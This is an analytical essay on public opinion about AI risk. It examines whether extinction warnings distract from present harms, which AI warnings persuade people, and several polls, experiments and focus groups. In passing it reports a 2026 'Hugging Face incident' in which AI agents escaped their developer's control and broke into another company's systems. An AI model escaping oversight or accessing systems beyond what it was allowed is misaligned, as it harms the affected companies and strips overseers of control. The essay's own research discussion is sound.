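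Job loss may be more salient than these polls suggest, because a person who fears losing work to AI could choose either AI or the economy when a pollster lists them separately. Seismic's respondents ranked unemployment above AI, but some may have meant unemployment caused by AI. The most common top concern in the NBC poll was the cost of living, which could include electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) found that anger over data centres in Pennsylvania, where the cost of living was already a dominant concern, went along with fears about utility costs and jobs.

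Nobody knows how many voters who name jobs, prices or the economy as the top issue are thinking mainly of AI, but so few voters name AI itself that even a small fraction would change its share considerably. If 35 percent of voters named one of those issues and one in ten of them was thinking mainly of AI, counting them would add 3.5 points to AI's share, more than doubling the 3 percent in the NBC poll.

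People often think about AI in economic terms. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) found that half the UK public expected AI's effect to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. In the Chapman survey, more Americans feared AI hurting the economy than feared it replacing people at work. Marketplace's correspondent concluded that people worry about AI's effects on the whole system, not about robots taking their own jobs. But the two fears overlap, since mass job losses would hurt the economy.

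There are also reasons to think the overlap is limited. Economic problems such as high prices were among voters' main concerns long before AI became prominent, and they affect nearly everyone, but GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, finds that only a minority of people worry about AI replacing their own jobs. Worry about other people's jobs may be a weaker reason to put the economy first than worry about one's own bills.

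People with the most at stake do raise the subject themselves. Mills reports that young union members in Michigan told Mamo about the stress of starting careers that AI might end, and that some worried about taking on debt to learn skills AI would make useless. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard similar fears from students, including skilled programmers. These are anecdotes from people who were already talking about politics or technology, but they fit Jain's idea that an issue becomes salient when people feel it in their own lives.

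Even people who have lost work to AI may not name AI as the problem. Mamo mentioned possible rules on AI-related layoffs but acknowledged that it is hard to tell when automation is responsible for a job loss. An employer may leave positions unfilled, and an applicant who never hears back can't know that software now does the work. That person would probably tell a pollster that the most important problem is jobs. If this is common, AI could take many more jobs while the share of people who name it as the top problem hardly changes.

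Pollsters could measure the overlap by asking everyone who names the economy what is causing its problems, without suggesting AI. They could also show half the sample a list with a single entry for AI and the other half a list with "job losses caused by AI" as a separate entry. They could then check whether the extra answers came from people who would otherwise have chosen the economy.

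## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Experiments, unlike polls, can show whether extinction warnings make people less worried about present harms. The most direct evidence comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in total.

The three studies found no consistent evidence that extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms. In one study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms lower, but a larger study three weeks later did not find this effect. Confidence in the overall result depends largely on how to interpret this disagreement.

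### How the three studies worked

In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects without differences in tone or political slant. The headlines covered familiar themes. University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises a commentary in which Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and three colleagues identified four main narratives about the technology, including existential risk, present harm to society, and the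 case for developing AI quickly because its benefits outweigh its risks.

| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | What they rated | Statements rated in each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability | One, chosen at random |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact | One, chosen at random |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact | All, in random order |

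After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi doubted the capability question because it mixed different things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood and impact. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact, to check the earlier results and to see how much people's answers to the three questions differed. Nobody could take part in more than one study.

Hoes and Gilardi also publicly registered their hypotheses before each study, which stops researchers from searching the data for a striking result and then claiming they had predicted it. They registered 69 hypotheses in all and included the distraction hypothesis every time.

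The analysis treats existential and immediate risks as separate, and a statistical check supported this. People's ratings of the existential statements tended to move together, as did their ratings of the immediate ones, but the two sets formed distinct clusters. Distinct clusters can still be correlated, so this is compatible with the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the others too.

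### What the extinction headlines changed

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. A P-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the headlines had no effect. A P-value shown as 0.00 is less than 0.005.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
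| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

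The headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. The change is small, as one would expect from five short texts, but it shows that people took the headlines in. If they hadn't, the failure to find that the headlines distracted people from present harms would mean very little.

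The result on the ten-point scale is consistent with the others, though it looks weaker. A ten-point scale has nine steps and a five-point scale has four, so a rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale corresponds to about 0.56 on the ten-point scale. The ten-point estimate is 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.61, which includes 0.56.

For immediate harms, six of the seven estimates are positive. People who had just read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, and such harms as slightly more likely, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Only the increase in Study 1 is convincing by itself, and it comes from the question that mixed likelihood with capability. The other increases are small enough to be due to chance, given the number of tests.

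The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, or nearly 5 percent of the scale. That is the largest change in any rating of immediate harm, and critics of extinction warnings would expect a drop.

### Why the number of tests matters

A result usually counts as statistically significant if its P-value is below 0.05. If a treatment has no effect, about one test in twenty will still meet that threshold by chance. Testing 69 hypotheses would then produce three or four false positives on average, and the chance of at least one would be 97 percent if the tests were independent. The tests in these studies overlapped, so the exact figure would differ, but some false positives would still be likely.

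Researchers therefore adjust their P-values upwards. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P-value by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, also common, is less severe. It sorts the P-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by half that number, the next by a third, and so on. Its aim is to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

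The adjusted P-values in Study 3, which had 24 hypotheses, closely follow the Benjamini–Hochberg pattern. A P-value of 0.02 becomes 0.22, about 11 times as large, while 0.27 roughly doubles and 0.59 rises by a fifth. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied them all by the same factor, up to the maximum of 1.

After adjustment, the fall in Study 2 has a P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is still some evidence of a fall, almost exactly as strong as it would have been at 0.049.

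Relying on the correction is also a problem here because it is designed to prevent false positives, while Hoes and Gilardi's main conclusion is that an effect is missing. A stricter test makes a real effect easier to miss. The distraction hypothesis was also their article's main question rather than one of dozens of side issues, so there is a case for applying a lighter correction to it. Without any correction, the fall in Study 2 would be highly significant. The better reason to doubt it is that the same effect did not appear in Study 3.

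### How large a fall Study 3 rules out

Study 3 found that the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, with a P-value of 0.45. Those two numbers are enough to work out roughly how precise the estimate was. A P-value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

Study 3 is therefore compatible with any change from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40, including no change, but is hard to reconcile with a larger fall. The average on a ten-point scale would drop by 0.18 if 18 people in every 100 lowered their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs. The same calculation for the likelihood of immediate harm gives an interval of −0.18 to 0.32.

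The headlines in Study 3 almost certainly did not have an effect as large as the one in Study 2. If the true effect were a fall of 0.42 points, a study as precise as Study 3 would detect it about four times out of five, and would produce an estimate of +0.11 or higher less than once in a thousand times.

But no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. A study may find no effect because there isn't one, or because the study was too small to detect it. Researchers therefore have to decide how small an effect would be too small to matter, and then check whether the interval excludes everything larger. Study 3 rules out a fall of half a point but not a fall of a tenth of a point, which might matter if people read such headlines every week and the effects added up.

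The two studies' estimates also differ by 0.53 points, a gap that would arise only about once in a hundred times if the true effect were the same in both. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, whereas all those in Study 3 were American, and the headlines may have affected people differently in the two countries. People may also answer differently when they rate a single statement instead of a whole set. Or the fall in Study 2 may have been due to chance, which is more plausible for a result that stands out among so many.

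A reader with no reason to prefer either study could average them, which gives a change of about −0.16 points, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.05. The evidence about impact alone is therefore consistent with a small amount of distraction or with no effect.

In Study 2, the headlines that lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points also raised their perceived likelihood by 0.36 points, so it is not obvious that they reduced concern about these harms. For example, if a participant would otherwise have rated job loss 7 on both scales, the average changes would bring those ratings to 6.58 for impact and 7.36 for likelihood. Multiplying them, which is only a rough guide on scales like these, gives 48.4 instead of 49.

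People may have rated the impact of job loss lower without changing their minds about it. The question asked how "significant" the impact of each outcome would be, and people who have just read about human extinction may have a higher standard for what is significant.

### Whether the ratings could have detected distraction

A more serious difficulty is that none of the three questions measured attention. A student who watches a football match the night before an exam is distracted from the exam, but would probably still rate it as just as important and just as likely to take place. Similarly, news about extinction could take up time someone would have spent thinking about facial recognition without changing their opinion of it.

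The questions did not directly measure concern either. According to the article's abstract, people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says they are "much more worried". But participants rated immediate harms higher only for likelihood and capability, not for impact. Most polls that ask about concern find the same order, so the claim is probably true, but the evidence for it comes more from those polls than from this experiment.

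Participants could also rate everything highly. As with the lists of harms in opinion polls, rating extinction highly didn't require rating bias lower. Psychologists sometimes speak of a "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. Agar and Vilaça connect this idea with AI in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They extend the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charisma from people to threats. A charismatic threat might take up more of people's limited worry than it deserves.

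The results from Hoes and Gilardi fit poorly with the idea that AI harms share a limited pool of worry, because reading about extinction mostly left concern about other AI harms unchanged or slightly higher. But a person who becomes more afraid of AI might worry less about climate change or crime, and comparing AI harms only with one another would not show this.

Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could help with several of these problems. Across the three studies they measured 19 outcomes, including how important people thought other societal issues were. Participants also ranked outcomes by impact in Studies 1 and 2, and by likelihood in Study 2. A ranking is a stricter test than a rating, because extinction can only move up if something else moves down. The article's main text doesn't include the ranking results. If extinction overtook job loss in the rankings while the ratings stayed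 the same, critics would have some support for a mild form of distraction.

Participants could also support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Signing takes slightly more commitment than choosing a number, but "responsible development" covers both present harms and extinction, so a signature would not show which one the signer had in mind. In Study 2, participants also gave their views on AI policies. Policy questions would be more useful if they separated measures against bias or job loss from measures against loss of control. The article's main text gives no results for the petition or the policy views, but Hoes and Gilardi have put the data and code in a public archive.

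Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. But a newspaper editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has less room for one about wrongful arrests. The experiment also included a group that read about immediate harms, and comparing that group with the extinction group would estimate how replacing one kind of story with the other affects readers' concern. If articles about wrongful arrests increase concern about wrongful arrests, readers who get extinction stories instead will miss that increase, even if the extinction stories don't themselves reduce concern.

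A better test of attention would make people divide limited time or money. Researchers could let participants choose which of several articles to read next, or split a small donation between a charity that works on extinction risk and one that helps people harmed by automated decisions. They could also wait a week and ask everyone, without suggesting answers, what worries them about AI.

### Short texts and stubborn opinions

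Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, while the critics are worried about years of news coverage. A brief experiment could miss distraction that builds up slowly. It could also miss distraction if short texts of any kind hardly change people's views about present harms.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment from March 2024, a few weeks after Study 1. Participants read short texts in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060, while a control group got no date. The dates made little difference to how worried people were about losing jobs. Professor Anil Menon concluded that "Americans’ beliefs about automation risks are stubborn".

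If telling people directly that AI may take their jobs within two years barely changes their worry about job loss, an article about something else probably wouldn't change it much either. The lack of distraction in Study 3 may therefore reflect fixed opinions on job loss as much as the effect of extinction warnings. This doesn't make distraction more likely, because opinions that resist direct argument should also be hard to distract people from, at least in the short run. But it is worth checking whether headlines about immediate harms raised the ratings of those harms. If they had little effect, the ratings may have been too insensitive to detect distraction. The article charts these ratings for every group in Study 3, but its text does not estimate the difference.

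People's estimates of extinction risk seem easier to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

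Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. The poll had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Although the poll was anonymous, some people may have given the answer that seemed polite because the speaker was in the room. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result. But most of these weaknesses affect the size of the rise more than its direction, and the headline experiments found a change in the same direction.

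The most useful result of the Harvard survey is the difference between newcomers and others. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. The groups are too small for the percentages to be reliable, but the pattern makes sense because people who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

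The same problem affects the headline experiments. By February 2024, warnings about extinction had been in the news for most of a year, and many people in the control group must have seen some of them. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the message, rather than the effect of hearing it for the first time. If the 2023 warnings had distracted people from present harms, the control group would have been distracted too, and the comparison would not have shown it.

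Kestin and Soares did not ask about job loss, bias or any other present harm, so their survey can't show whether an hour on extinction reduced those concerns. Adding two or three questions to the form at such events would take little effort. Comparing the answers with those of people who attended a talk on another subject would be a much stronger test than showing people a page of headlines.

Another limit is that the data are from early 2024, when AI agents were far less capable and the incidents of summer 2026 had not happened. Readers today may find a headline about extinction more believable, which could make it more distracting. It could also make present harms seem more serious, because a system that escapes its developers' control is evidence that AI is dangerous in general. The 2024 results do not show which effect would be larger.

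The effect of extinction warnings may also depend on politics. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their opt-in samples by ideology and gender. Since then, concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. If the two groups now react to extinction news in opposite ways, their reactions could cancel out and leave an average effect close to zero.

### A 2026 experiment with longer texts

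Study 3 comes closest to a replication, but the same researchers ran it only three weeks after Study 2. A more recent experiment by a different team gives some indirect evidence. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026. To check that reading could change opinions at all within one session, they gave one group excerpts from three published articles on the dangers of AI, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

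This "Doomsday" group had 100 members, and Hou and colleagues kept the 97 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions before and after reading. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but their views on whether AI would replace human work hardly changed.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A high P-value can mean either that there is no effect or that there isn't enough data to tell. A Bayes factor helps separate these cases by comparing how probable the results are with and without an effect. A factor near 1 means that the data can't distinguish between the two. For the replacement of human work, the results were 7 times as probable if reading the articles had no effect, which is moderate evidence that it had little or none. For AI's effect on society,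 the results were about 147,000 times as probable if reading the articles had an effect.

Participants judged AI's effect on society more harshly after reading the articles. This is some evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, since distracted readers might have been expected to judge its effect less harshly. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the articles also covered major harms to society, and participants may have been reacting to those parts.

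The questions on work are also an imperfect measure of concern about job loss. They covered, for example, whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer an AI to a human in those roles. Someone could expect AI to match doctors and be happy about it. The stable answers show only that frightening articles did not make people think AI was less able to replace workers.

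The design also has problems. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, so the changes could partly come from answering the same questions twice. The questions about safety testing were different before and after reading. If the later ones prompted more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more reliable.

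It was unclear whether the articles increased agreement that people could lose control of AI, perhaps because the group was small and these questions also differed before and after. Hoes and Gilardi had groups large enough to detect much smaller changes, and they compared readers with people who had read nothing. Hou and colleagues used longer texts and surveyed participants more recently, but their experiment is a much weaker test of whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

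### How far the conclusion goes

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper says that warnings about existential risk "do not distract" from immediate harms. In the results section, they say more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and the data support only this weaker claim. They also acknowledge the fall in Study 2 there, which the abstract does not mention.

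In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. This is a fair description, because an automatic distraction should have appeared in Study 3, where participants answered soon after reading. Gilardi adds that public debate should not be "either-or". This view is reasonable, but the experiments can show only that readers don't have to choose between the two concerns, not how much time or money each one deserves.

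Some people who take extinction risk seriously thought the result was obvious. They reasoned that learning a technology is dangerous in one way gives people no reason to think it is safer in other ways, and may well make them more suspicious of it generally. Most of the estimates are consistent with this. The evidence that extinction headlines increased concern about present harms was convincing only in Study 1, and in Study 3 none of the four increases was significant after correction. Some of them nevertheless said that there was a clear increase, at least as large as the one produced by headlines about present harms.

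Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University who is sceptical of many claims about AI, praised the article and said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He did not change his mind because of the experiment, since he had done so for other reasons more than a year before the article came out.

The experiments do not settle the wider versions of the distraction hypothesis. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

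Distraction could also work in the other direction, since people who hear a lot about bias and job loss might come to see extinction as a fantasy or assume that fixing today's systems will make future ones safe. A finding that extinction warnings do not reduce concern about present harms does not show whether this happens, because the two effects need not be symmetrical. Hoes and Gilardi's article charts how each group in Study 3 rated existential risks, including the group that read only about immediate harms. Its main text does not estimate how those headlines affected the ratings, but someone could do so with the public data.

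## Tests of which AI warnings persuade people

Several groups have tested which warnings about AI do most to persuade people or make them want to act. The tests are meant to help campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation decide which harms to talk about. The distraction experiments also showed people warnings about AI, but Hoes and Gilardi measured whether a warning about extinction lowers concern about present harms.

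A low score for extinction in a message test is not evidence for or against the distraction hypothesis. An extinction warning could be less persuasive than one about job loss and leave concern about job loss unchanged, or it could be the most persuasive warning and draw attention away from everything else. The test is more relevant to the claim that gradual harms go unnoticed, because it shows whether people respond to such harms once someone points them out.

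### A comparison of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed the messages to 1,063 people in the United States, recruited through five online panels. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

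Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

According to the results section, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". *Messages, frames and messengers*, a blog post by a communications practitioner, repeats the abstract's claim as a finding.

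The results also don't show that people generally prefer warnings about gradual harm. Inequality and mental health problems mostly build up slowly, and messages about them did nearly as badly as those about existential risk. Messages about jobs and children may have done well because people already cared about those topics, regardless of how quickly the harm happens.

### How MaxDiff scoring works

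The comparison of 18 messages used MaxDiff, and the simplest way to score a message in this format is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages in total, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 60 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person, or about 3,540 times across the sample. If people picked one message as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be (1,100 − 700) / 3,540, or about 0.11. Scores can range from −1, if people pick a message as worst every time they see it, to 1, if they pick it as best every time.

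Every set produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all 18 would prompt people to contact their representative. A message can also rank first without persuading anyone. The low score for existential risk therefore shows that people found those messages less compelling than the others, but not that the messages had no effect.

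MaxDiff has an advantage over ratings because it doesn't let people call every message very compelling. Chance matters little with this many answers. If people had picked at random, a message's score would have been within about 0.02 of zero 95 percent of the time. Real answers are a bit noisier because some people like a message much more than others do.

The choice of messages is a bigger source of uncertainty, because only three represented each theme. One mental health message, about an AI that "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real", did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged zero. Three different messages about existential risk might have done better or worse than those tested.

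The test also measured what people thought would make them act, which can differ from what actually does. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked political action with the threat to their own job. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The highest-scoring theme may therefore be less useful to campaigners than its score suggests.

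### Three explanations for the weak response

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people may respond badly to warnings about extinction.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they play down or reject the message. The paper suggests that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch attention and then trigger this defence.

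The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. If an AI system's ability doubled every year, it would be 1,024 times as great after ten years. Someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict only 11 times. Warnings that AI could soon improve itself rapidly may sound unrealistic to people who think this way.

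The third is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people know someone who has lost a job, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Research on other subjects supports all three effects, but the message test can't show which of them, if any, explains the low score, because extinction messages differ from job messages in all three ways at once. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring these mechanisms and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

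The ranking hints that fear of death is not the main obstacle, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health. The paper also describes great public interest in suicides linked to chatbots, which are stories about death. It argues that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on self-reference, and the film's success is some evidence against the idea that people turn away from messages about mass death.

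The self-reference explanation fits the results better, since most people can relate to jobs and children. But the mental health theme did poorly, partly because of one message, even though many people have personal experience of mental health problems. None of the other themes depends clearly enough on exponential growth to test the second explanation.

Researchers could separate the effects of three features of a warning by changing one at a time and keeping the rest the same. One version might mention death and another only a permanent loss of control. Some versions could describe rapid AI self-improvement and others a slower path to the same outcome. Another version could set the story in the reader's own town.

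### A British trial that measured action

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology founder, describes a larger test by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. The March 2026 trial had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on an index, at 100, while job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

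Extinction came last in both this British trial and the American test. Because the two used different methods in different countries, their agreement makes the low rank more credible than either result alone would. The order of the other harms is less certain. Job loss came first in the American test and well behind environmental harm in the British trial, but the American test had no environmental theme.

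Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more likely to act on harms that were happening now or that affected others they felt responsible for. This partly fits Daniel Gilbert's argument that people respond to threats that are immediate and morally offensive. But Gilbert's main example of a threat that fails to alarm people was global warming, and in this trial a warning about environmental harm did best. People may respond to gradual harm when they can blame a company for it. People who anger easily may also be more likely to sign petitions about anything.

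The post compares these results with events outside the trial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This is a poor comparison because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The post also reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years in Seismic's five-country survey. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who used the same survey, describe this concern as steady at around 60 percent.

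### Focus groups and a real incident

The American tests and trials described so far took place before the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a real example of AI agents escaping their developer's control. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held as details of the incident were coming out. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, which shows how they react to each part of it. Engagious tested its scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

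The scripts began with current problems such as job losses, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risk and regulation. The first-round scripts cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future risks as implausible fearmongering.

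The focus groups were small and non-random, so they are weak evidence about how much the incident mattered. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't judge the size of the effect. The script also changed in other ways that could have made it more convincing. The second version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction or Hollywood, which may have made sceptics more willing to listen. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, and the dehumanising claim scored much better.

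A better test would have randomly given half of the second-round participants the company leaders' warnings and the other half the incident, with everything else the same. That would also have removed the effect of the two or more weeks between rounds, during which AI was often in the news.

The "dumber" argument failed to persuade people. Users of AI did not think it was making them less intelligent, though many participants worried about its effect on children's education and development. Like Anthropic's figures on cognitive dependency, this fits the narrower claim that people miss a gradual harm in themselves, but the users may have been right that AI had not harmed them.

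The focus groups may also help explain why conservatives were no more concerned about extinction in YouGov's September poll than in 2023. If most conservatives had never heard of the Hugging Face incident, it could not have alarmed them, though it might have if someone had explained it to them, as Engagious did.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Messages in a MaxDiff test are only about a sentence long, and a case for extinction risk may need more time. The Harvard audience of March 2026 spent about an hour on the subject. Soares based his talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Its title is the slogan that Trippenbach and colleagues thought might put people off. Kestin and Soares report several changes among the 89 people who answered both surveys, in addition to the rise in the average estimate of the risk.

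| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of existential risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Share who put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Average confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median rose much more than the average because people chose from seven broad ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, a 20-point rise that can happen when only a few people move up one range. The average rise of 6.4 points is a better guide to how much the audience changed its mind.

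Estimates rose less among people who had already heard more about the subject. The average rise was 12 points for those who had heard a little, 10 points for a moderate amount and 3 points for a great deal. Among the ten self-described experts, estimates fell by an average of 4 points.

This self-selected audience was far from typical even before the talk, when 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. The audience's estimates of the risk were also far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. People who avoid thinking about death probably didn't attend, so we can't learn from this event whether the book's title puts them off.

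About 180 people attended the event and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those did not answer the second. They may have found the event less persuasive, or left early. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The survey still shows that arguments about extinction can persuade some people. But nobody measured whether the people who changed their minds went on to sign a petition, give money or write to a politician.

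### Whether extinction warnings only lack examples

Extinction warnings seem to be better at changing beliefs than at prompting action. The Harvard audience raised its estimates of the risk, and the headlines in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. But extinction warnings ranked last in the tests where people were asked about action. A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still doubt that a petition would help, so persuading more people of the danger may not produce many more campaigners.

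The Engagious results suggest that part of the problem is a lack of examples. This fits the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Both tests that ranked extinction last took place before the Hugging Face incident, so extinction might score higher in a new test. However, the incident is only partial evidence of extinction risk. Agents breaking into another company's systems shows that developers can lose control of AI, but many more things would have to happen for AI to kill everyone on Earth.

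An example of AI harm may not have to be real to persuade people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read stories about AI risk with different kinds of victim. The kind of victim affected readers' concern almost entirely by changing how vivid the risk seemed, and hardly at all by changing how controllable it seemed. However, the effect was very small, and vividness may go along with other qualities of a good story.

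In a pilot study by Wilson, who argues for more public outreach on AI risk, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence centered on a fictional young businessperson. Afterwards, 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because respondents may exaggerate to be polite. But they are further evidence that a warning can have some effect without a real disaster to point to.

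A lack of real examples also can't fully explain why messages about extinction scored low. There are plenty of real examples of AI harming people's mental health, yet messages about this did poorly in the American test. Messages about AI-made weapons of mass destruction did better, even though no such weapon has killed anyone. Familiarity may matter more than whether AI has already caused the harm, since nearly everyone has heard of nuclear weapons.

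Researchers could test why extinction warnings fail by randomly assigning people to read about extinction or job loss, with or without a description of a real incident, and then asking them to sign a petition. An incident would probably strengthen both warnings. If it strengthened the extinction warning much more, that would be good evidence that extinction warnings fail because they lack examples. If the extinction warning still drew far fewer signatures, a more likely cause would be that extinction is distant from everyday life or that people feel they can't prevent it.

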